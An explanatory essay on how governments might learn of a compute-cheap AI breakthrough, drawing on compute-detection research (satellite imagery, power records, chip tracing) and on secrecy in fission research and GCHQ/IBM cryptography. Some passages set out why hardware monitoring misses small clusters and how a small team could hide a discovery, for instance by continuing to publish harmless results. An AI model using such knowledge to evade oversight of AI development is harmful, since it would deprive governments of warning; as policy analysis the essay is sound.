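# How governments would learn that a compute-cheap AI breakthrough has happened

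## What a compute-cheap breakthrough is and what it takes for a government to know of one

A compute-cheap AI breakthrough is a new method that produces much more capable artificial intelligence (AI) on hardware that a small organisation can obtain. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Engineers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. They often give a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would do the same work. One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

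The best-known AI systems of recent years are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Developers have improved them in large part by using more compute, which is easy to see. A few factories make the chips, which fill warehouse-sized buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Governments that want to know who is working on powerful AI have therefore looked mainly at hardware. Some have set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

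A breakthrough that needed little hardware would give them none of those signs. A state would have to learn of it from papers and code, spies, insiders, reports required by law, effects that anyone could notice, or a discoverer who chose to tell. The discoverer is whoever first has the working method, whether a person, a team, a company or an agency. The home state is the state under whose law the discoverer works.

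### Idea, demonstration, scale-up

A new AI method usually begins as an idea, which requires no compute and exists only in heads, notebooks and conversation. Next comes a working demonstration, in which a few people write the code, train a small system and find that it beats what the same machine could do before. Scale-up follows when someone with far more hardware uses the same method to train a large system.

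The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took little compute to develop. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, called P100s. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculates that all the training in that paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could do in eleven hours. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 500,000 times as much. A search for large machines would almost certainly have found GPT-4, but the same search in 2017 would have missed the Transformer.

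Most advances become important and visible during scale-up. A compute-cheap breakthrough in the strict sense is already important when it is demonstrated, or becomes important after a scale-up to a few dozen chips. Researchers dispute whether any such method exists.

### Byrnes's argument and the replies to it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works largely from neuroscience, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one does, and that a small team could take it from unimpressive results to superintelligence with almost no warning. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain.

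Byrnes starts from the human brain. He argues that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout, and that the design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that there is a fairly simple method of learning that nobody has found, and he thinks LLMs lack it and always will. Once somebody finds it, he expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022, or 2 × 10²² FLOP with GPT-4 as the benchmark. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough, though in practice researchers would probably use about ten H100s. Ten H100s at full speed would need a little over three weeks for that many operations, so his numbers are at least consistent with each other. He does not defend the compute estimate in the essay, and he calls it a guess based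 on opinions about what the brain computes.

The part about speed matters more to a government. Byrnes estimates that getting from a "seemingly irrelevant" system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He expects this to take at most two years, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might go from one to the other within a week. He reasons that LLMs are useful early because they get most of their ability by imitating human writing, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess from scratch, did this and passed human level with little extra effort from its makers. Byrnes argues that any obstacle keeping a brain-like system from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything LLMs can't already do, so it would look like a minor academic specialty until very near the end.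 Its makers would also have little reason to sell it, because they would need no revenue to buy chips and could spend their time improving it. Once the method got out, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system. Byrnes guesses that this is 5 to 25 years away but adds that nobody knows.

In the comments under the essay, a critic named Ryan gave the main reply. He argued that before anyone has the finished method, someone will have a worse version that is still worth running on a very large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, some developer with far more chips will have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research. He also doubted that a method with a simple core can be developed quickly. A 30-page guide could convey the core of modern LLMs, he wrote, yet they took many years of research.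 He estimated that even for AlphaZero, going from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so partial copies of the brain's method should be useful too. Byrnes answered that the test is whether a system does something impressive that LLMs cannot do, and that a copy missing an essential part would fail it.

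For a government, the two views differ in how much warning they imply. If Ryan is right, a large, expensive and conspicuous version will come a year or more before the compute-cheap one, so a search for hardware could find it. If Byrnes is right, the only early evidence will be a handful of toy results in a field that hardly anyone follows. His case relies on an interpretation of the brain that nobody can check until somebody builds such a system. But a compute-cheap method need not resemble the brain, and governments would still face the problem of noticing one even if he is wrong that LLMs will fall short.

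### What new methods have cost so far

Past LLM research gives some evidence of how much compute a discoverer needs. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first phase of training an LLM, that were used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s. About half would also have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, which was around 10²¹ FLOP, or a day and a half for eight H100s at full speed. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed many chips at once for a short test.

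These figures leave out failed experiments, later checks on bigger models, and everything that private companies keep to themselves. Excluding the nine, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold, which would bring the median innovation to around 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett also notes a bias toward overstating the compute needed, because the papers record what researchers used when chips were plentiful, and people with few chips would find ways to test an idea with less compute.

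Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. If half of the useful ideas can be discovered on a cluster that small, a government that monitors hardware will miss those discoveries.

Other work suggests that it may not miss their effects. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from small models, one at a time and in combination, and could account for less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for methods they did not test brought the total to under a hundred. They concluded that most of the rest depends on scale.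 They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM, the design it displaced, was about 8 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. The estimated gain rises to about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017 and about 350 at those of 2023, but these two figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a better-tuned LSTM might shrink them.

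Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research institute Epoch AI, names the two kinds. A compute-independent advance helps at small scale and keeps helping as models grow. A compute-dependent advance helps only with a lot of compute and may do harm with less. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago tested several advances on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent ones together gave a gain of about 3.5, while the literature credits the Transformer with 10 to 50 at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. These results support Gundlach and colleagues but are not a full replication, because the team sorted the advances partly by reading the literature and tested them at only one model size.

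Both findings hold for the Transformer. Eight P100s were enough to find it, and its lead over the LSTM widened as compute grew. A government will probably miss the discovery of such a method but has a fair chance of seeing the scale-up, because only someone with a large data centre can get the full gain. If a method gives its full gain on ten chips, the government has no such second chance to notice it. The compute-independent advances on record have been small, and none comes close to what Byrnes describes. This is evidence that a compute-cheap breakthrough is unlikely in any given year.

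The record of past algorithmic progress does not rule out a compute-cheap breakthrough, because it covers LLMs and Byrnes's claim is about something other than LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) discussed published estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. He has since said that such gains, to the extent they are real, come from the way LLMs depend on data and compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the scale-dependence of past advances as weak evidence that past progress is not a valid basis for forecasting future progress.

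Gundlach and colleagues warn that a new method may look modest in a small trial and turn out to be transformative, and that some methods may look worse than those they would replace. The discoverer may therefore not know how good the method is. Tom Davidson, whose objection Josephson reports, thinks that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson grants part of this but replies that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. That many chips can still be hidden, as the figures for cooling and power will show, so a well-equipped team could become convinced that it had made a large advance before an outsider saw any sign of it.

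In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the standard reason for still watching the big companies. Cheaper training lets more groups reach a given level of capability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But cheaper training also lets the largest spenders go further for the same money, so they reach each new capability first, and smaller groups follow after what Heim and Pilz call a critical period. Governments can use that period to prepare if the companies tell them what they have found. Heim and Pilz assume that everyone gets the efficiency improvements equally, which isn't true for as long as a small team keeps its method secret.

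### Why a search for hardware fails

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a computing site must be to escape detection. The paper is about enforcing international agreements on AI, but the same physics applies to any government trying to find whoever made a breakthrough.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has to get rid of that much heat. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have any cooling towers. Satellites can find such a site. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents instead uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses air-conditioning units like those on 43%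 of American commercial buildings. One automated classifier of satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below.

Electricity records also become less useful for finding a site as it gets smaller, because it has fewer distinguishing features and more buildings resemble it. Worldwide there are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for a determined agency to check. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, the draw of 100 H100-equivalents, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have loads of a similar size.

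Sales records are of limited help in finding a compute-cheap breakthrough. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Tracing the missing chips would help little, because a server with eight H100s looks the same from outside whether it sorts medical images or runs a new learning algorithm. Divided into groups of eight, the 20.2 million chips would make about 2.5 million clusters, nearly all of them lawful and most of them doing routine work.

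The limit of 10,000 rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public literature, but they would need a thousandfold improvement to detect ten H100s. The analysis does not cover consumer graphics cards, though Byrnes estimates that one might be enough. Clusters just below the limit already matter in practice. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the preprint behind Josephson's post, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, while a Meta model that did no better took 30.84 million on the superior H100. Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but if they are right, the training needed about 2,000 chips for two months, well under the size that satellites find reliably.

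Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only ingredients of AI research that leave much of a physical footprint. To learn about the rest, a government can recruit or interview people (human intelligence), intercept communications or enter computer systems (signals intelligence), and read papers, code, patents and job advertisements (open-source intelligence). Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, though the number depends heavily on who is included.

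### When a government knows

A government can hold evidence of a breakthrough for years without knowing that one has happened. An indication is evidence of the breakthrough that a government could see, whether or not anyone there understands it. Recognition occurs when officials who are able to act believe that a breakthrough has probably happened. Confirmation occurs when the government has tested the claim or obtained the method.

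An analyst at a research agency may understand a paper perfectly but is not "able to act" without a route to someone who can open an inquiry, fund a test or warn a minister. Otherwise, the government has only an indication. Officials may also believe the analyst but lack the legal power to enter a laboratory or demand its code. Once they have the code, confirmation can be quick, because a government laboratory can also run a method that needs little compute. If they have only a rumour, they must first get hold of the method. If the method is compute-dependent, a small test may give a disappointing result and lead officials to dismiss the method wrongly.

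A paper announcing a compute-cheap breakthrough could look unremarkable when it appears. Multi-query attention, though not such a breakthrough, shows how this can happen. The technique reduces the memory that a language model needs, and its inventor published it in 2019. Josephson recounts that the benefit was not apparent at once because the first tests used small models, for which memory was not a major concern. Any official could have read the paper the day it appeared, but almost nobody could have seen more in it than a modest saving. As models grew, the technique was used in PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder, among others.

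Suppose that four researchers get such a method working in January and post a paper with toy results in March. A ministry's analyst files it with the week's other papers. In October a second group copies the method and gets startling results. An adviser hears of them and in November convinces the officials who can act. The detection lag, the time from the first working demonstration to recognition by a given government, is ten months. During the first two months nothing was public, and only a spy, an insider or the researchers themselves could have told the ministry. During the other eight the evidence was public, but no one at the ministry understood it. If the second group had found the method on its own, that would have been independent rediscovery, which can reveal a method even when the discoverer publishes nothing.

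Each government has its own lag. The home state can question the discoverer, shares a language and usually some trust with them, and is the most likely to hear from them directly. An ally often depends on the home state, so its lag includes the time the home state takes to decide to share, unless the ally's own experts find out first. A rival can't expect to be told, so it has to steal the secret, wait for publication or find the method itself. Publication gives all of them the indication on the same day, and from then on the quickest is the one whose specialists read closely and can reach someone in power. Before publication, a rival with an agent inside the laboratory may recognise the breakthrough before the home state, which has no particular reason to watch its own small companies, even knows that the laboratory matters.

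## Nuclear fission, 1938 to 1942: scientists' letters and a silence in the journals

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. Their paper on this process, nuclear fission, appeared in January 1939, and physicists in other countries confirmed the result within weeks. Every government with access to a science library then had the same evidence at almost the same time, but governments took anywhere from months to nearly four years to act on it.

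A nucleus releases a great deal of energy when it splits. A weapon can use that energy only if each split also releases enough neutrons to cause more than one further split, which physicists call a chain reaction. In early 1939 nobody had counted those neutrons, and only a few laboratories could. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes the idea of an atomic bomb as common knowledge that year. Most nuclear physicists thought the bomb was so remote that the next generation would build it, if anyone did.

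### How four governments came to take fission seriously

The United States Navy heard first, in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for its representatives to meet Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist. According to Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the Navy expressed interest and asked for further news but did nothing else.

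In Europe one paper prompted most of the warnings. On 22 April 1939 the journal *Nature* printed an estimate by Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. According to Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army on 24 April. In the English version of their letter on the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, Harteck and Groth predicted an explosive far more powerful than any conventional one and said the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. After the war Harteck attributed the letter to the lack of support for research at the time. An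 official who suspected the physicists wanted money would have been partly right, but the warning was still sound. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences at about the same time, though Weart is less sure that the French paper was the reason.

In each case the warning came from physicists working on the subject, and none of these accounts describes an official noticing the result without help. Officials took much longer to believe it.

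The news reached the American government slowly. In July 1939 Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, two Hungarian refugee physicists, went to see Albert Einstein. Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August, ended with the news that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium (Einstein (1939), German edition, *Brief Albert Einsteins an Präsident Roosevelt über die mögliche Entwicklung einer Atombombe*). Alexander Sachs, a New York acquaintance of the group, took the matter to Roosevelt in the autumn. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which first met on 21 October and reported on 1 November that a bomb was possible.

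The committee had its first $6,000 by February 1940, and the first research contract, for $40,000, began that November. A year later sixteen projects had about $300,000 between them, while one radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had several million. Smyth treats spending as a rough index of activity, and it is also a fair guide to how strongly officials believed in the work. By that measure, the United States had not yet recognised the breakthrough when it formed the committee in October 1939. Recognition came in the autumn of 1941, when Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, took the question to Roosevelt. The decision to enlarge the programme followed in December.

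Britain had moved faster because of a second discovery. Physicists had pictured a bomb containing tons of natural uranium. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Britain, concluded that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions readily, to make a bomb. They reported this to the government in a memorandum and did not publish it. A British review reached an optimistic conclusion in July 1941. Bush heard of it informally that summer, but the official report, dated 15 July, did not reach his deputy until 3 October, eleven weeks later.

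The Frisch-Peierls memorandum resembles a compute-cheap breakthrough more closely than Hahn's paper does. Frisch and Peierls reached the result by calculation and did not publish it. The British government learned of it because they chose to report it.

Germany gained nothing from being the country where fission was discovered, because Hahn and Strassmann published at once. The German army started a uranium project later in 1939, but it never got far. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the Nazi government was in no hurry to use the research.

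Soviet officials had good advice from their own scientists. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated the conditions for a nuclear explosion in 1939 and 1940, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Maslov (1941) urged the defence commissar to begin military work, arguing largely from published foreign papers (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Leading scientists in Moscow disagreed. The order that officially started the Soviet project is dated 28 September 1942 (*Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, Wilson Center Digital Archive).

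| Government | First known warning to officials | Months since December 1938 | Official commitment | Months since December 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 1939 | 3 | Decision to enlarge the programme, December 1941 | 36 |
| Germany | April 1939 | 4 | Army research project later in 1939, but no large bomb programme | under 13 |
| Britain | Spring 1939 | about 5 | Optimistic official report, July 1941 | 31 |
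| Soviet Union | Possibly spring 1939; February 1941 at the latest | 5 to 26 | Decree of September 1942 | 45 |

Officials don't deserve all the blame for the delay. Fermi, Joliot and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted in 1939 that anyone would build a bomb soon, and they were right about a bomb made of natural uranium. Britain's lag was only a little over a year if counted from the Frisch-Peierls calculation. An early result can be public and correct before anyone knows the facts that make it dangerous, and a government that reacts to every such result will usually be wrong.

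### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, years before anyone knew of a material that would sustain one. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His British colleagues thought that the reaction wouldn't work and that scientific secrecy was improper.

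When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard again urged secrecy. Fermi's reply, by Szilard's account, was "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable him if they agreed to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 16 March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

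The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and had just sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to ask the journal to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate.

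Joliot refused to join the pact. Smyth attributes this to a single letter in the *Physical Review*, sent before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who used the participants' papers and interviews, found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees backed. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed for work on nuclear power. He also thought that the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news release had meanwhile given him the false impression that the main result was already public. He cabled that he favored publishing, and Columbia then gave up on secrecy too.

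On the day of that last exchange, his team sent *Nature* the paper that led Thomson, Joos, Harteck and Groth to write to their governments. The agreement among nearly all the other laboratories collapsed because his refused to join.

Scientists adopted secrecy later, and piecemeal. Those in Britain, France and Germany began to withhold papers after war broke out in September 1939, but American journals kept publishing. Szilard held back his paper on reactors in February 1940. That April, an admiral at a meeting of the uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and the government did nothing more. Pegram then persuaded Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a reactor. German scientists later got the absorption figure wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned instead to heavy water, which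 was much scarcer, and never had enough of it.

In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published the first step on the route to plutonium, the other bomb material, without seeing the connection to a bomb. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, took the opportunity to write to journal editors, proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks sensitive American work on fission had stopped appearing. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, were published in April 1946, according to APS News (2024).

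### What Flerov inferred, and what the spies already knew

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov co-discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. By 1942 he was a junior officer. When he got hold of some recent foreign journals, he saw that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from them, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to say that the Soviet Union should build one too. The blogger Ptak adds that nobody in America had responded to Flerov's 1940 paper, which was also suspicious for such an important result.

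The evidence for this famous story is thin. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* describes Flerov pressing the same case on his old superior, Igor Kurchatov, and then on Stalin, but does not mention journals. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

Soviet spies had learned of Western work on a bomb before Flerov suspected it. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that shortly after the German invasion of June 1941 Soviet intelligence reported massive British and American efforts to develop a fission weapon. A popular account, Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, describes a report from London about a British commission on the bomb, with an estimate that the weapon might be ready in two years and some details of a plant for separating uranium. Flerov could not have learned such details from missing articles. But the word "massive" was premature for the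 American effort, which had cost about $300,000 by November 1941.

Both kinds of evidence seem to have influenced Stalin. According to an archive's note on a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, Stalin's security chief, Soviet scientists as well as intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Missing articles had one advantage over a spy's report, since an enemy could hardly have withheld them to mislead one particular reader. Even so, about a year passed between the first intelligence reports and the decree.

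Germany apparently drew no such conclusion. Walther Gerlach, who ran the German project at the end of the war, told other captured scientists in August 1945 that his side had known absolutely nothing about enemy work on uranium.

### When silence is evidence

A silence is informative to the extent that it would have been unlikely without a secret. In terms of odds, an observer multiplies the odds that secret work exists by the ratio

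P(silence if there is secret work) / P(silence if there is none).

The ratio is high when a field used to publish freely, its known authors all stop at once, and there is no innocent explanation. Fission met the first condition well, since the work of 1939 was published openly. It only partly met the second, because European scientists began to withhold papers after September 1939, while American papers on fission kept appearing until the middle of 1940. The American authors then stopped within a few weeks of one another, and by 1942 a reader of the journals could see that fission had disappeared from them.

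The silence could also have had an innocent cause, because the United States was at war by 1942. Smyth notes that various kinds of war work absorbed so many physicists that Breit's committee had almost nothing left to review. A sceptic in Moscow could have supposed that the fission specialists were all building radar, as many physicists were. If such a silence had a 90% chance of occurring with a bomb project and a 30% chance without one, it would be three times as likely with a project, and an observer who began with even odds should end at 75%. That would justify a serious inquiry but hardly a national programme. Flerov could be more confident because he knew the physics and had reason to think a bomb feasible before he checked the journals.

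People also hide only what they know to be important, so silence in the journals can't point to a discovery whose importance its discoverers missed. McMillan and Abelson published a step towards plutonium because they did not realise what it could be used for. A researcher who finds a new learning method and thinks it a curiosity will publish it too.

### AI companies that already keep quiet

AI researchers used to publish freely. Google's researchers described the Transformer in a 2017 paper. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it was trained. In 2025, the press reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on what its researchers may publish. Some start-ups have never published anything, so an observer could not notice them stopping.

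AI companies have an ordinary commercial reason to withhold their methods, because a method that a competitor can copy is worth less. If a leading company has a 95% chance of withholding its best methods when it has made a breakthrough and a 90% chance when it hasn't, withholding is only about 1.06 times as likely with a breakthrough as without one, so an observer learns almost nothing from it. There are also far more authors to track. An observer in 1940 could have listed the people who mattered in fission, but Scher's rough count for frontier AI is tens of thousands, and many of them stop publishing only because they have changed employers.

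Silence may still be a useful sign on a narrower scale. If one team inside a company stops publishing on one subject while colleagues under the same rules continue, company policy can't be the whole explanation, although a planned product might be. Silence from university groups and small independent ones is more informative, because they normally want their work to be read. Suppose there are 2,000 such groups in fields where a compute-cheap method might turn up, and a tenth of them go quiet each year because of new jobs, lost grants or parental leave. A group that made the breakthrough and stopped publishing would then be one of about 200. No minister could act on odds of 1 in 200, but a small office could talk to 200 groups in a year for far less than a search for hardware would cost. The office would need somebody who had already been following the field, as Flerov had, and who could ask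 the right questions.

A careful discoverer could avoid a noticeable silence in the journals by continuing to publish old or harmless results. A small team would also find secrecy easier than Szilard did, because he needed the consent of laboratories in several countries, and four people with a few chips would need only to agree among themselves. The main risk to their secret would be that someone else made the same discovery and, like Joliot, preferred to publish it.

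### The second chance that a bomb gave

The comparison with fission fails after the discovery. The first American bombs came six and a half years after fission was discovered, according to *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb*. In between, the United States had to obtain uranium ore, build vast plants and employ tens of thousands of people, any of whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit (a later section covers such spying against AI laboratories). A government that had ignored its physicists in 1939 still had years to learn of the project.

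A rival could miss even large plants. Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that in the late 1940s the United States knew very little about the Soviet project's progress, and its estimates of when a bomb would be ready varied widely. It learned for certain that the Soviets had a bomb from their first test, in August 1949. American officials had only just organised a system to detect such tests at long range, and Holloway thinks the test might have remained secret without it.

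A compute-cheap breakthrough would involve no ore, no industrial plants and no explosion that instruments could detect from another continent. If Byrnes is right, its makers would finish within two years. A government that failed to notice that a small team had stopped publishing might get no other sign until somebody used the result.

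## Secret discoveries in cryptography, 1970 to 1997

One mathematician working with pencil and paper can find a new way to make or break codes. Cryptography is therefore a closer parallel to a compute-cheap AI breakthrough than fission is, because the discovery doesn't require building a plant. Two important discoveries of the early 1970s, one at a British intelligence agency and one at an American company, stayed secret for years until other people rediscovered them independently.

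### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. Each person publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. This works because some calculations are much easier to do than to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant but takes far longer to recover them from the product.

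James Ellis, who worked for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, was the first to think of public-key encryption. His secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, showed that such a system could exist in theory, but not that anyone could devise one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method using large primes in November 1973. Two months later Malcolm Williamson described another in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*. It relied on the difficulty of computing logarithms in a finite field, which means working out which power of a known number leaves a given remainder.

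GCHQ made no use of either method at the time. Ellis had hoped to save money on distributing keys, but Cocks recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency correctly judged his method too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow. GCHQ still kept the work secret. Ellis later explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists want to publish first because their work becomes valuable by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know least about it.

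Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University reached the same idea independently. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the history centre of the American National Security Agency (NSA), describes what happened inside the two agencies. Diffie and Hellman presented the concept at a conference in June 1976 but had no practical method. In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the idea could work but that Diffie and Hellman had little notion of how to do it. Within about a month they had a method, which relied on the same mathematical difficulty as Williamson's. On 15 October, shortly before their paper appeared, NSA official Andrew Arenth wrote a memorandum headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

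Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then found essentially the same method as Cocks. *Scientific American* described their method, RSA, in August 1977. The three researchers offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope and received 7,000 requests, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine.

The public did not learn of the British work for another twenty years. Times Higher Education's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* dates GCHQ's release of the first papers to 16 December 1997, three weeks after Ellis died. It also reports that Diffie accepted that the agency had invented the method in parallel, which gave outsiders a reason to believe that GCHQ had not written the papers afterwards to claim the credit.

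### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

The second discovery was a way of attacking ciphers. In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes part of the message with bits of the secret key, then passes the result through tables called S-boxes.

An attacker who follows one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every step. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts two chosen messages and follows the difference between them. The cipher mixes in the key with an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕, and for any message parts a and b and key k,

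(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than chance would. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which one of the sixteen possible output differences occurs for 8 of 32 input pairs, where an even spread would give 2. An attacker who chains such biases across the rounds and collects enough pairs of messages can work out the key.

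Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, disclosed that the design team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, called it the "T attack", and chose the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules private because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers.

Outsiders could see that IBM was hiding something about DES. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in the late 1970s that IBM had not shared all its design criteria with a technical workshop, and that IBM said the NSA had asked it not to discuss sensitive findings from the agency's tests. Many people suspected that DES had a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The secret was actually that DES was stronger than it looked. As with the missing papers on fission, the silence showed that there was a secret,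 but this time most of those who noticed it guessed wrong about what the secret was.

Researchers rediscovered the technique piece by piece. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published a version of the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990), dated 19 July, gave the fullest treatment. Full DES held up well. According to Coppersmith, the best version of Biham and Shamir's attack needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, all of which the attacker would have to get the target's own machine to encrypt.

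### How long the secrets lasted

| Discovery | First found | Found again in the open | Interval | Public learned who was first | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 | 27 years 11 months |
| Method using large primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months | December 1997 | 24 years 1 month |
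| Method using logarithms | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months | December 1997 | 23 years 11 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, July 1990 | about 16 years | May 1994 | about 20 years |

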